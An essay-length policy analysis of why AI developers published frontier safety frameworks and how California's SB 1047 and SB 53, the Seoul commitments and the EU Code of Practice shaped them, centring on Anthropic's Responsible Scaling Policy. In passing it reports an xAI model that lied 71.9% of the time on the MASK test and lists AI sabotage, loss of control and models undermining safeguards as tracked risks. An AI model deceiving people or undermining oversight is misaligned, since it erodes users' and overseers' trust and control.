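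Most of the other frameworks appeared at around the same time. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and found that more than half had announced them in 2025. SB 53 passed that same year, but METR had already listed all twelve companies in March, about four months before Wiener turned the bill into a transparency law.

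METR's list in December named the same twelve companies. No new company joined it while the law was taking shape, or in the first months after Newsom signed it. If companies wrote frameworks because they expected a law, some would probably have joined in that period. Their absence is only limited evidence against that explanation, because the largest American developers already had frameworks and most of the remaining companies had little reason to fear SB 53.

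### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published its policy nearly five months before SB 1047, but after Wiener's outline, which had its own number, SB 294. TIME reported on the outline on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published. BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023) followed on 14 September.

SB 294 was an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do and can't go through the normal process at that stage of the year. It never advanced, but *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described something very like a company framework. Developers would have to "practice responsible scaling" and tell the state which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to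 add unpredictable new abilities to a model. A reviewing body would assess the plans and carry out further audits where needed.

Anthropic's policy came out six days after the bill's outline. That is too soon for the outline to have prompted it, since the company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy. A common source better explains why the two are similar, though Anthropic's leaders could have heard about the bill earlier, because Wiener had consulted people in the industry.

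Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Wiener's office consulted ARC on the bill and quoted Christiano in the announcement as saying that California could hold developers accountable by requiring safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* cited the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach when it announced the policy.

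The evaluators at METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) on 26 September, a week after Anthropic, and wrote that they had been consulting with several parties. A footnote cited Wiener's press release, a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic's announcement. A state senator, a minister and a company had all taken up the same idea within weeks, apparently after talking to the same small group of people. It would therefore be misleading to say that Wiener copied Anthropic or that Anthropic anticipated him.

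METR openly wanted the idea to become law eventually. It thought a good policy would state the limits of what a developer could safely handle, the protections it needed, how it would test for danger, when it would pause, and how outsiders could check on it. Companies could adopt such policies quickly, which would "provide a testbed" for later regulation. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators would eventually have tested practices to draw on and experienced people to hire. It did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies, because outsiders would probably want higher standards.

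Some readers suspected that the policies would delay regulation. In the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post defending the idea, one critic was disappointed that ARC and Anthropic had not said plainly that voluntary commitments were insufficient. METR now says in its post that it does not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". But METR edited that paragraph on 26 October 2023, after feedback of this kind, so it is evidence of what METR wanted to make clear a month after publishing the post. The footnote explaining the edit does not mention the passages about a testbed.

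Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR and later joined Anthropic, recalled in February 2026 that there had been three goals: to push companies to finish their safeguards in time, to build agreement about the risks, and to test practices that could feed into policy. He had hoped that governments would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum if political support for regulation proved strong. If support was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

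Karnofsky's recollection should be treated with some care, because he was defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of a unilateral pause, a change he had spent about a year arguing for. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, but METR gave pauses more prominence in its original post, writing that if the tests were accurate enough, one should expect AI development to halt wherever dangerous capabilities appeared. His memory of the policy goal is more reliable, because METR had used the word "testbed" in 2023, before anyone knew whether a law would follow.

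### What the companies said

Anthropic gave several reasons for its policy at the time, and they suggest different motives. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, its chief executive gave a safety motive, tracing the policy to the difficulty of measuring risks in such a fast-moving technology. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic welcomed Britain's support for such policies and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them. It then said "This motivated the publication" of its own policy. "This" most naturally refers to the wish that competitors would follow, though a British official could have read it as referring to Britain's support.

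In the second version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to provide "a prototype for other companies" and perhaps to "inform regulators about possible best practices". In 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped that such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". This matches what it had written earlier, so the template explanation is unusually well supported for Anthropic.

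OpenAI's early statements were about safety and governments. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, from October 2023, announced a team to track catastrophic risks and a policy to govern the company's response, which would extend its existing safety work. That month OpenAI also described its plans to the British government, in a document that AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* summarises as an account of progress on the voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July. The framework followed in December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

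*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says the UK government asked leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas before the Bletchley summit, with "responsible capability scaling" listed first. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all replied. The government did not threaten legislation in its request. Its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that the accompanying guidance did "not represent government policy that must be enacted".

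A request alone produced few frameworks. In its reply (AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*), Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's practices for the most capable models and tied many of its answers to its July commitments. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did not publish frameworks until 2025, after promising in Seoul to do so by a fixed date.

Microsoft and Meta both cited the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says that it "has its genesis in" them, and Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) says the company was publishing "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul. Neither company linked its framework to California. But Meta also argued that a "balanced approach to risk assessment" would keep the United States competitive, so it had policymakers in mind as readers.

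The dates support Meta's and Microsoft's statements but not OpenAI's. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the company's framework as part of its progress on the promises from Bletchley and Seoul, but OpenAI had published that framework five months before the Seoul summit. A company can describe almost any existing practice as fulfilling a later promise, and Meta's "in line with" could mean no more than that.

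A firm lobbying against SB 1047 would have been unlikely to announce that the bill had already persuaded it to write a framework, so companies' silence about California is weak evidence that the bill did not influence them.

### The veto as a test

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 was close to a natural experiment. If companies had been writing frameworks mainly to prepare for the bill, they could then have stopped work on unfinished ones and let existing ones lapse.

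Three companies published their first frameworks during the nearly eight months SB 1047 was pending, and seven did so in the six months after the veto. Anthropic released version 2.0 of its framework 16 days after the veto, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Such a document takes longer than 16 days to rewrite, so Anthropic must have drafted much of it while the bill's fate was still open. It could have shelved the draft after the veto, but it published it.

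The veto also makes it unlikely that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wrote their frameworks to stop SB 1047. The time to do that was before the votes in August 2024, when Meta was arguing that the bill would harm innovation, but Meta published its framework four months after the veto. The Seoul promise could have served the same purpose with less effort, and the companies made it on the day the Senate passed the bill, although the two host governments had chosen the date. If anyone meant the promise to prevent a law, it backfired, because the bill's supporters were soon quoting it in the Assembly as proof that the requirements were reasonable.

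The veto is much less useful as a test of whether companies expected *some* law. Newsom's message endorsed safety protocols, and he appointed experts to advise on the next attempt. On 7 January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a single paragraph stating an intent to establish safeguards for frontier models. The EU's AI Act was already law, and its duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. In October 2024, a company's lawyers could reasonably have told it that the veto had only delayed legislation.

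The Seoul deadline fell in the same months. When Meta published its framework, the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted that several more would follow within a week, as companies tried to look as if they were keeping their promise before the summit. Other frameworks did follow in February. Because the post made its prediction in advance and based it only on the deadline, it is better evidence of the deadline's influence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

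The cost of compliance also complicates the test. A company that expected to spend millions might well have stopped after the veto. But a framework can be a short document with few firm commitments, like Cohere's, which came last in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. If a framework takes a few employees a few weeks, even a small chance of a future law could justify writing it, and a veto that reduced the chance from, say, 60% to 30% would not change the company's decision.

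### Whether the wording moved towards the bills

If a company wrote its framework to prepare for a particular statute, the framework should resemble that statute. There is little to compare with SB 1047, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the Senate passed the bill, and none of them published a major revision before the veto.

The frameworks that came out a few months later look more like the Seoul promise than like the vetoed bill. The promise covered development as well as deployment, whereas the bill's final text restricted only release and use. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Both commitments matched what the companies had agreed in Seoul, though the companies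 could also have taken the idea from Anthropic.

A company that expected SB 1047 to pass would have needed to start early on its most demanding duties, such as the annual audits, but Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI made almost no commitments on external audits in their frameworks.

Microsoft's framework does share one number with SB 1047. The company assesses any model whose initial training takes more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the bill. But President Biden's executive order had used that figure before the bill did. By February 2025 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, President Trump had revoked the order, and SB 53 did not yet contain a threshold. Microsoft was probably using what had become the customary number. It justified the threshold by citing an "(imperfect) correlation" between computing power and performance, and said it would revisit the figure.

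OpenAI's April 2025 revision moved away from California's list of dangers by leaving radiological and nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories. In 2023, OpenAI's new team was to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as both of Wiener's bills did. The tracked categories in version 2, according to METR, are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

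Any influence of SB 53 would be easiest to see in frameworks published between July 2025, when Wiener added the bill's substantive provisions, and the end of September, when Newsom signed it. Two companies published new versions in that period. xAI released its full framework in August, leaving out the specific capability thresholds of its February draft just after an Assembly committee had added such thresholds to the bill. The new version did contain a firm limit of another kind. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding.

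Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September, contains the clearest trace of a legal text in any of the frameworks, but that text is the EU's Code of Practice, published two months earlier. The company promised to update its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it had "reasonable grounds to believe the adequacy of the Framework" or its adherence to it had been "materially undermined". The Code sets almost the same condition in almost the same words, and METR prints both passages. In the same part of the document, Google DeepMind also adopted the EU's term "systemic risk" and added harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and SB 53 does not, to the dangers it tracks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) later added harmful manipulation too.

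Companies borrowed phrases from the EU once it had published detailed instructions under a law already in force, which shows that a legal text can change a framework in ways that are easy to spot. No comparable phrases from SB 1047 or SB 53 stand out in the frameworks of 2024 and 2025. However, comparing phrases could miss preparation for SB 53, because it let companies describe their own approach and they could prepare for it without changing the text.

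### Companies beyond the bills' reach

The expectation of a Californian law is a poor explanation for the frameworks that Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic published. Naver is South Korean, G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian, and Magic is a small American start-up that builds coding models. None was an obvious target for bills aimed at the largest training runs.

Their contents support that view. Cohere's framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. A company preparing for a law on mass-casualty weapons would have chosen other subjects. Magic's framework is closer to the early ones, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

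All four companies signed the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies signed originally, and four more had joined by March 2025. All twelve companies with a framework were among these twenty signatories. The first three already had frameworks when they signed, so signing may not have caused all twelve to publish.

Signing also did not ensure that a company published a framework. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a suitable one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The same six had lacked one in March. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

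Of the twenty signatories, nine of the eleven American companies published frameworks that METR counts, compared with three of the other nine. The expectation of an American law could explain this difference, since American companies had the most to fear from one, but so could the fact that the American group includes most of the world's largest developers. These have more staff to write such documents, more journalists watching them, and models nearer the danger thresholds.

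The French company Mistral is a useful test of the legal explanation because it faced the EU's AI Act. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, but it still had no published framework at the end of 2025. This may be partly because, under the EU's Code, companies give their framework to the regulator and need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. A count of published frameworks could therefore miss some that companies wrote because of a legal duty.

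### Why there is no clean estimate

Ideally, one would measure the effect of an expected law by comparing two similar groups of companies, only one of which expected it, but no such groups exist. The large American developers faced pressure from California, the EU and the summit organisers at the same time, and the companies that faced less legal pressure were also smaller or further from the frontier. The rate of publication was 48 percentage points higher among American signatories than among the others, but that difference would include the effects of size, money and public attention, which cannot be separated in a sample of twenty.

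The explanations also overlap. Companies may have signed the Seoul commitments partly because they thought governments would legislate if they refused. In that case the commitments' deadline explains when they published, and the possibility of a law helps explain why there was a deadline. Expected law could also have acted through competition. If Anthropic published to influence legislators and OpenAI then published to keep up with Anthropic, the prospect of a law contributed to OpenAI's framework even if nobody at OpenAI considered it.

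Internal company records could settle some of this. A 2024 budget request or legal memo that cited SB 1047 as the reason to start drafting a framework would be far stronger evidence than any public statement, as would a draft a company abandoned after the veto.

### The first adopters

Anthropic wrote its framework mainly because it was worried about its own future models and wanted to set an example for companies and governments. It gave these reasons in 2023, and its later conduct is consistent with them. It asked for a law that would make competitors publish similar documents, and it kept revising its own framework after SB 1047 was vetoed. Anthropic expected some kind of regulation, but it was trying to influence the law rather than prepare for it, and it partly succeeded with SB 53. Gallagher argues that getting anything passed meant working with the industry's existing approach, and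 Karnofsky likewise observed that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do.

Safety concerns, Anthropic's example and the Bletchley summit could each explain when OpenAI published its framework, and an expected Californian law adds little to the explanation. Google DeepMind's reasons are harder to judge. It published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, which suggests that it chose the date because of the summit, but it also knew about SB 1047, and the British government had asked it about the same subject seven months earlier.

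### The companies that promised in Seoul

Seven of the original sixteen signatories published their first framework after making the commitment to governments: Naver in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI in early 2025. That commitment is the best explanation for their frameworks. It explains the timing and why companies from four countries published them, and Microsoft named it as the origin of its framework. Expecting a law may have made the large American companies more willing to sign and follow through, but it was probably a secondary reason.

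The February deadline did more to get frameworks published than to make them good. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found nine days after the Paris summit opened that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, the two earliest adopters, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored well above the large American developers that first published in 2025. The early adopters had had longer to revise their work, but one would also expect this gap if they wrote frameworks because they wanted them and the others wrote them mostly to meet the deadline.

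### The latecomers

xAI is the one large developer whose finished framework arrived while SB 53 was close to passing. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and the full version came six months after the deadline. Here anticipatory compliance is at its most plausible, since xAI would soon need a framework by law and finished one about six weeks after Wiener expanded the bill. But it already owed one under the Seoul promise, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had just begun, and its text did not move towards the bill. Expected law probably affected when xAI finished the document more than what the company put in it.

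## How companies changed their frameworks once SB 53 applied

Before 1 January 2026, a company that broke its own published framework mostly risked embarrassment. From that date, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer each time the developer broke its framework.

### Precise promises and legal risk

Once the state can enforce a company's safety framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones. A company that promises to run its biology tests at least every three months breaks its framework if one round finishes three days late, but would not if it had promised to test "regularly". Precise promises earn more trust, which gives a company some reason to make them when the framework is voluntary. SB 53 allows vague promises because it requires companies to describe their approach but sets no standard for it.

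In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and one set had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and no state could fine it for them. Under a framework covered by SB 53, each of the same lapses might count as a failure to comply. The law exempts false statements made in good faith, but that exemption does not cover missed tests.

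The fine is a small part of the incentive. Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine by creating bad publicity and leading a court to order the company to hand over internal documents.

Anthropic predicted that giving the frameworks legal force would have a good effect. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it noted that companies would have to honour their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". In December, it wrote that the law ensured companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew. Companies must publish and justify material changes, so employees, journalists and competitors can see which commitments a company has dropped.

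Both predictions could be right. Companies might write vaguer promises because of the law and then keep them more reliably.

### Frameworks were already getting looser

Anthropic's policy had been losing detail since 2024. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic dropped the original sixfold safety margin and 1% budget for drawing out a model's abilities in favor of general requirements, such as matching the effort it expected from real attackers. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

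In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the few employees who could steal a model hardly affected the overall risk.

Anthropic made all these changes before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, and it published its reasons each time. So if a company made its framework vaguer in 2026, or published a justification for changing it, that is only weak evidence that the law encouraged it to do so.

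### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). Anthropic was the first major developer to explain in detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic could have used the RSP to comply, but kept it as a separate, voluntary policy.

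Anthropic said it would use the FCF to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would set out what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic added that it wanted the policy to stay focused on its most important measures instead of expanding to cover every legal duty. The two documents also differ in what they treat as a catastrophe. The RSP is concerned with dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which are far larger than the smallest incidents SB 53 covers.

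These are sensible reasons for having two documents, but the arrangement also has a legal advantage that Anthropic did not mention. If the FCF is the company's framework under SB 53, breaking a detailed promise in the RSP does not expose Anthropic to a penalty for non-compliance. SB 53 still applies to the RSP in part, because it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

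The table compares the FCF with the version of the RSP in force when Anthropic published the FCF, and with the version that followed two months later.

| | FCF, December 2025 | RSP 2.2, May 2025 | RSP 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
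| Thresholds | Tiers of capability for the listed dangers | Capability thresholds tied to required safeguards | Capability thresholds tied to company plans and to recommendations for the industry |
| Safeguards | An account of Anthropic's approach | Required before training or release could continue | Existing ASL-3 protections kept; many stronger ones only recommended |
| Discretion | Broad, according to Gallagher | Anthropic could lower safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations |
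| Status | Written to comply with SB 53 | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, charged that Anthropic's FCF was much thinner than its RSP and defined tiers of risk while attaching "no binding mitigations" to them. The second charge is too strong as a matter of law, because SB 53 requires a company to implement and comply with its whole framework. If Anthropic writes that it protects model weights in a certain way, it must do so until it changes the document.

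The charge is more persuasive as a criticism of the missing link between a model's danger and the company's response. Anthropic's website says that under the RSP, when models reach certain thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards", while the FCF "lays out" a system of tiers and "explains our approach to mitigations". On that description, the FCF contains no clear commitment to add safeguards when a model reaches a given tier. If a model moved up a tier and Anthropic added none, an outsider would struggle to identify a commitment that the company had broken.

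The two documents provide the best available test of whether making a document legally enforceable leads companies to write vaguely. In December 2025 the same company had two texts on the same subject, and the enforceable one made fewer firm promises. Fear of lawsuits would produce that result. But SB 53 mostly requires descriptions, so a company that was only trying to comply might have written much the same document.

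The FCF covers some dangers that the RSP no longer does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentioned cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of them. The law may therefore have kept them in a public document, though having the FCF may also have made Anthropic more willing to drop them from the RSP.

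### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The new version removed the company's commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

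Anthropic now promises to delay only in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that worried Anthropic most.

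Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but changed its commitment to security strong enough to stop theft by a state into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped its threshold for a model that could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure and the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

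Version 3.0 added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's public models and from any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models are also dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

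### The reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot control the risk from a whole industry. It said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

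Anthropic gave three other reasons. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company could not reach the highest levels of security alone. It cited a report by RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

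Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. If the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop, so he saw enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He did not think staff had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also argued that companies work hardest towards goals they can reach. The ASL-3 rules had led many teams to cooperate on blocking biological weapons requests, but the next level was so demanding that nobody knew where to start.

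Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the main change was that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short. They thought it was better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

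They still had several objections. A pause would have been a convincing alarm because Anthropic would have had to give up a great deal. It would not have the same effect if Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified releasing the model anyway. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It also could have made cheap, firm promises, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

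The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its framework. Gallagher saw those changes as evidence that even a safety-minded company drops its commitments when they apply to it alone, and argued for standards written by an independent body.

The argument from honesty is strongest for the pause, because Anthropic no longer expected to pause alone. It is weaker for the affirmative case, which Anthropic could have written regardless of what its competitors did, though the Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

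### No evidence that SB 53 caused the change

Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gave SB 53 as a reason for dropping the pause commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic listed the law among the old policy's successes, because California now required the kind of document Anthropic had pioneered. The new policy mentions SB 53 in a footnote, which leaves the law's definitions to separate compliance documents.

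The timing also makes SB 53 an unlikely cause. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began around early 2025, when the bill was only a paragraph stating an intent to legislate. By February 2026, Anthropic had already given California the FCF as its framework, so keeping the pause commitment in the RSP would have added little legal risk.

Anthropic said that setting "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals in its new Roadmap borrowed from the transparency approach it had been promoting for AI laws. This suggests that the company applied the same idea to its own policy and to legislation, but not that SB 53 made it change the policy.

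SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping a central promise. The company announced the change and Karnofsky defended it publicly, but the law was probably not the reason for this openness, because the RSP itself requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than the 30 days in SB 53.

### What Anthropic changed next

Anthropic updated the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought appropriate. Under the current text, it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the two situations where it promises to delay, but this commitment is very hard to break because it only requires consideration. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds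 of chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, from 8 July, relaxed Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff, and now requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. The update also added a requirement to tell the public, in general terms, when Anthropic redacts a report. It also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had already clarified in April and said was hard to put into practice. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed steady.

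Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. The *Risk Report* it published in August 2026 also has a section on changes to the policy.

Some early evidence suggests that non-binding goals can work. Anthropic's bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. In February, the company set itself the goal of finding them at least as well as all the programme's participants, and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system. This fits Karnofsky's view of achievable goals, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

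*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This came nine months after the company dropped its pause commitment. The decision shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise, but it was narrower than the old commitment because it covered releases and not training.

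Alongside the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for stronger laws on risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies and the speed of AI development. Amodei still considered stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic separately argued that Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic risk unless federal rules were at least as strong. These proposals partly answer Williams and Freund, who had said that a company blaming a collective action problem ought to press harder for regulation.

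### The EU's Code of Practice

The same companies also had to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

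The Code is more demanding than SB 53. The evaluator METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, with sections on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, when the developer expects its models to reach higher tiers, and how well its safeguards work. SB 53 doesn't require developers to forecast when their models will reach higher tiers or to decide how much risk is acceptable. A framework that became more detailed in 2026 may therefore have changed because of the Code rather than SB 53.

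Only the EU's Code covers harmful manipulation, the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale, so this risk helps to separate the Code's influence from SB 53's. Google DeepMind and Microsoft added it to their frameworks. Anthropic did not mention it in its December 2025 description of the FCF but included it in a description updated in July 2026. The EU is the most likely reason for all three additions.

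### The other companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. It found the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. SB 53 had already been in force for six months, so some of the approaching deadlines must have come from other laws.

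One would expect longer documents with few firm limits from a statute that lists topics without setting standards, and also from companies that already wrote this way before any law applied. Stelling and colleagues had found many of the same weaknesses in 2025.

Anthropic's use of two documents seems unusual. Gallagher described a "dual-track system" at Anthropic but named only one framework each for OpenAI, Google and xAI. A company with a single framework has a harder choice, since California can enforce any ambitious promise it makes there to impress the public.

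**Google DeepMind** seems to have added detail. Future AGI (2026), a software company's blog, describes new "Tracked Capability Levels" that give an earlier signal of danger, and dates the latest framework to 17 April 2026. The blog is out of date about Anthropic's policy, so its dates may be unreliable. Google DeepMind had mostly used a single level for each danger, so the new levels would fill a gap if the blog describes them correctly. They would also count against the idea that enforceable frameworks always become vaguer.

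**OpenAI** still had specific categories for models that might work against their developers. Singhal quotes its framework, under which OpenAI studies a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards. But OpenAI also benefited from unclear wording in February 2026, when critics accused it of skipping required safeguards and it replied that the relevant passage was ambiguous. This gives a company little reason to make its next version clearer.

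**Meta** commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Singhal points out that Meta decides what is acceptable. To prove a violation, California would probably have to show that Meta did not follow its own process or did not believe its own conclusion.

**Microsoft's** clearest addition in 2026 was harmful manipulation, which points to the EU.

Amazon and xAI had made some of the promises that would be easiest to enforce, such as Amazon's detailed security measures and xAI's limit on how often a deployed model could lie. If legal risk leads companies to write vaguely, one would expect them to remove passages like these first. If Amazon and xAI keep them, fear of the law probably does not strongly influence their wording.

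### Which changes came from California

The table sorts the main changes by how well the evidence connects them to SB 53.

| Change | Link to SB 53 | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic creates the FCF | Strong: Anthropic said so, and published it 13 days before the law applied | EU duties, which the FCF may also serve |
| The FCF covers nuclear, radiological and cyber risks after the RSP drops them | Moderate: SB 53 names all three | Anthropic's earlier practice; EU duties |
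| The FCF describes safeguards without clearly tying them to tiers | Moderate: the law asks for descriptions and penalises broken promises | A wish to keep the document simple |
| Anthropic drops the pause commitment | None found | Competition, unclear tests and the political climate |
| Anthropic starts publishing Risk Reports | Weak: similar content to the reports SB 53 requires | EU reports; Anthropic's earlier safeguards report |
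| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft add harmful manipulation | None: SB 53 does not cover it | The EU's Code |
| Google DeepMind adds earlier warning levels | None found | Better testing; EU duties |

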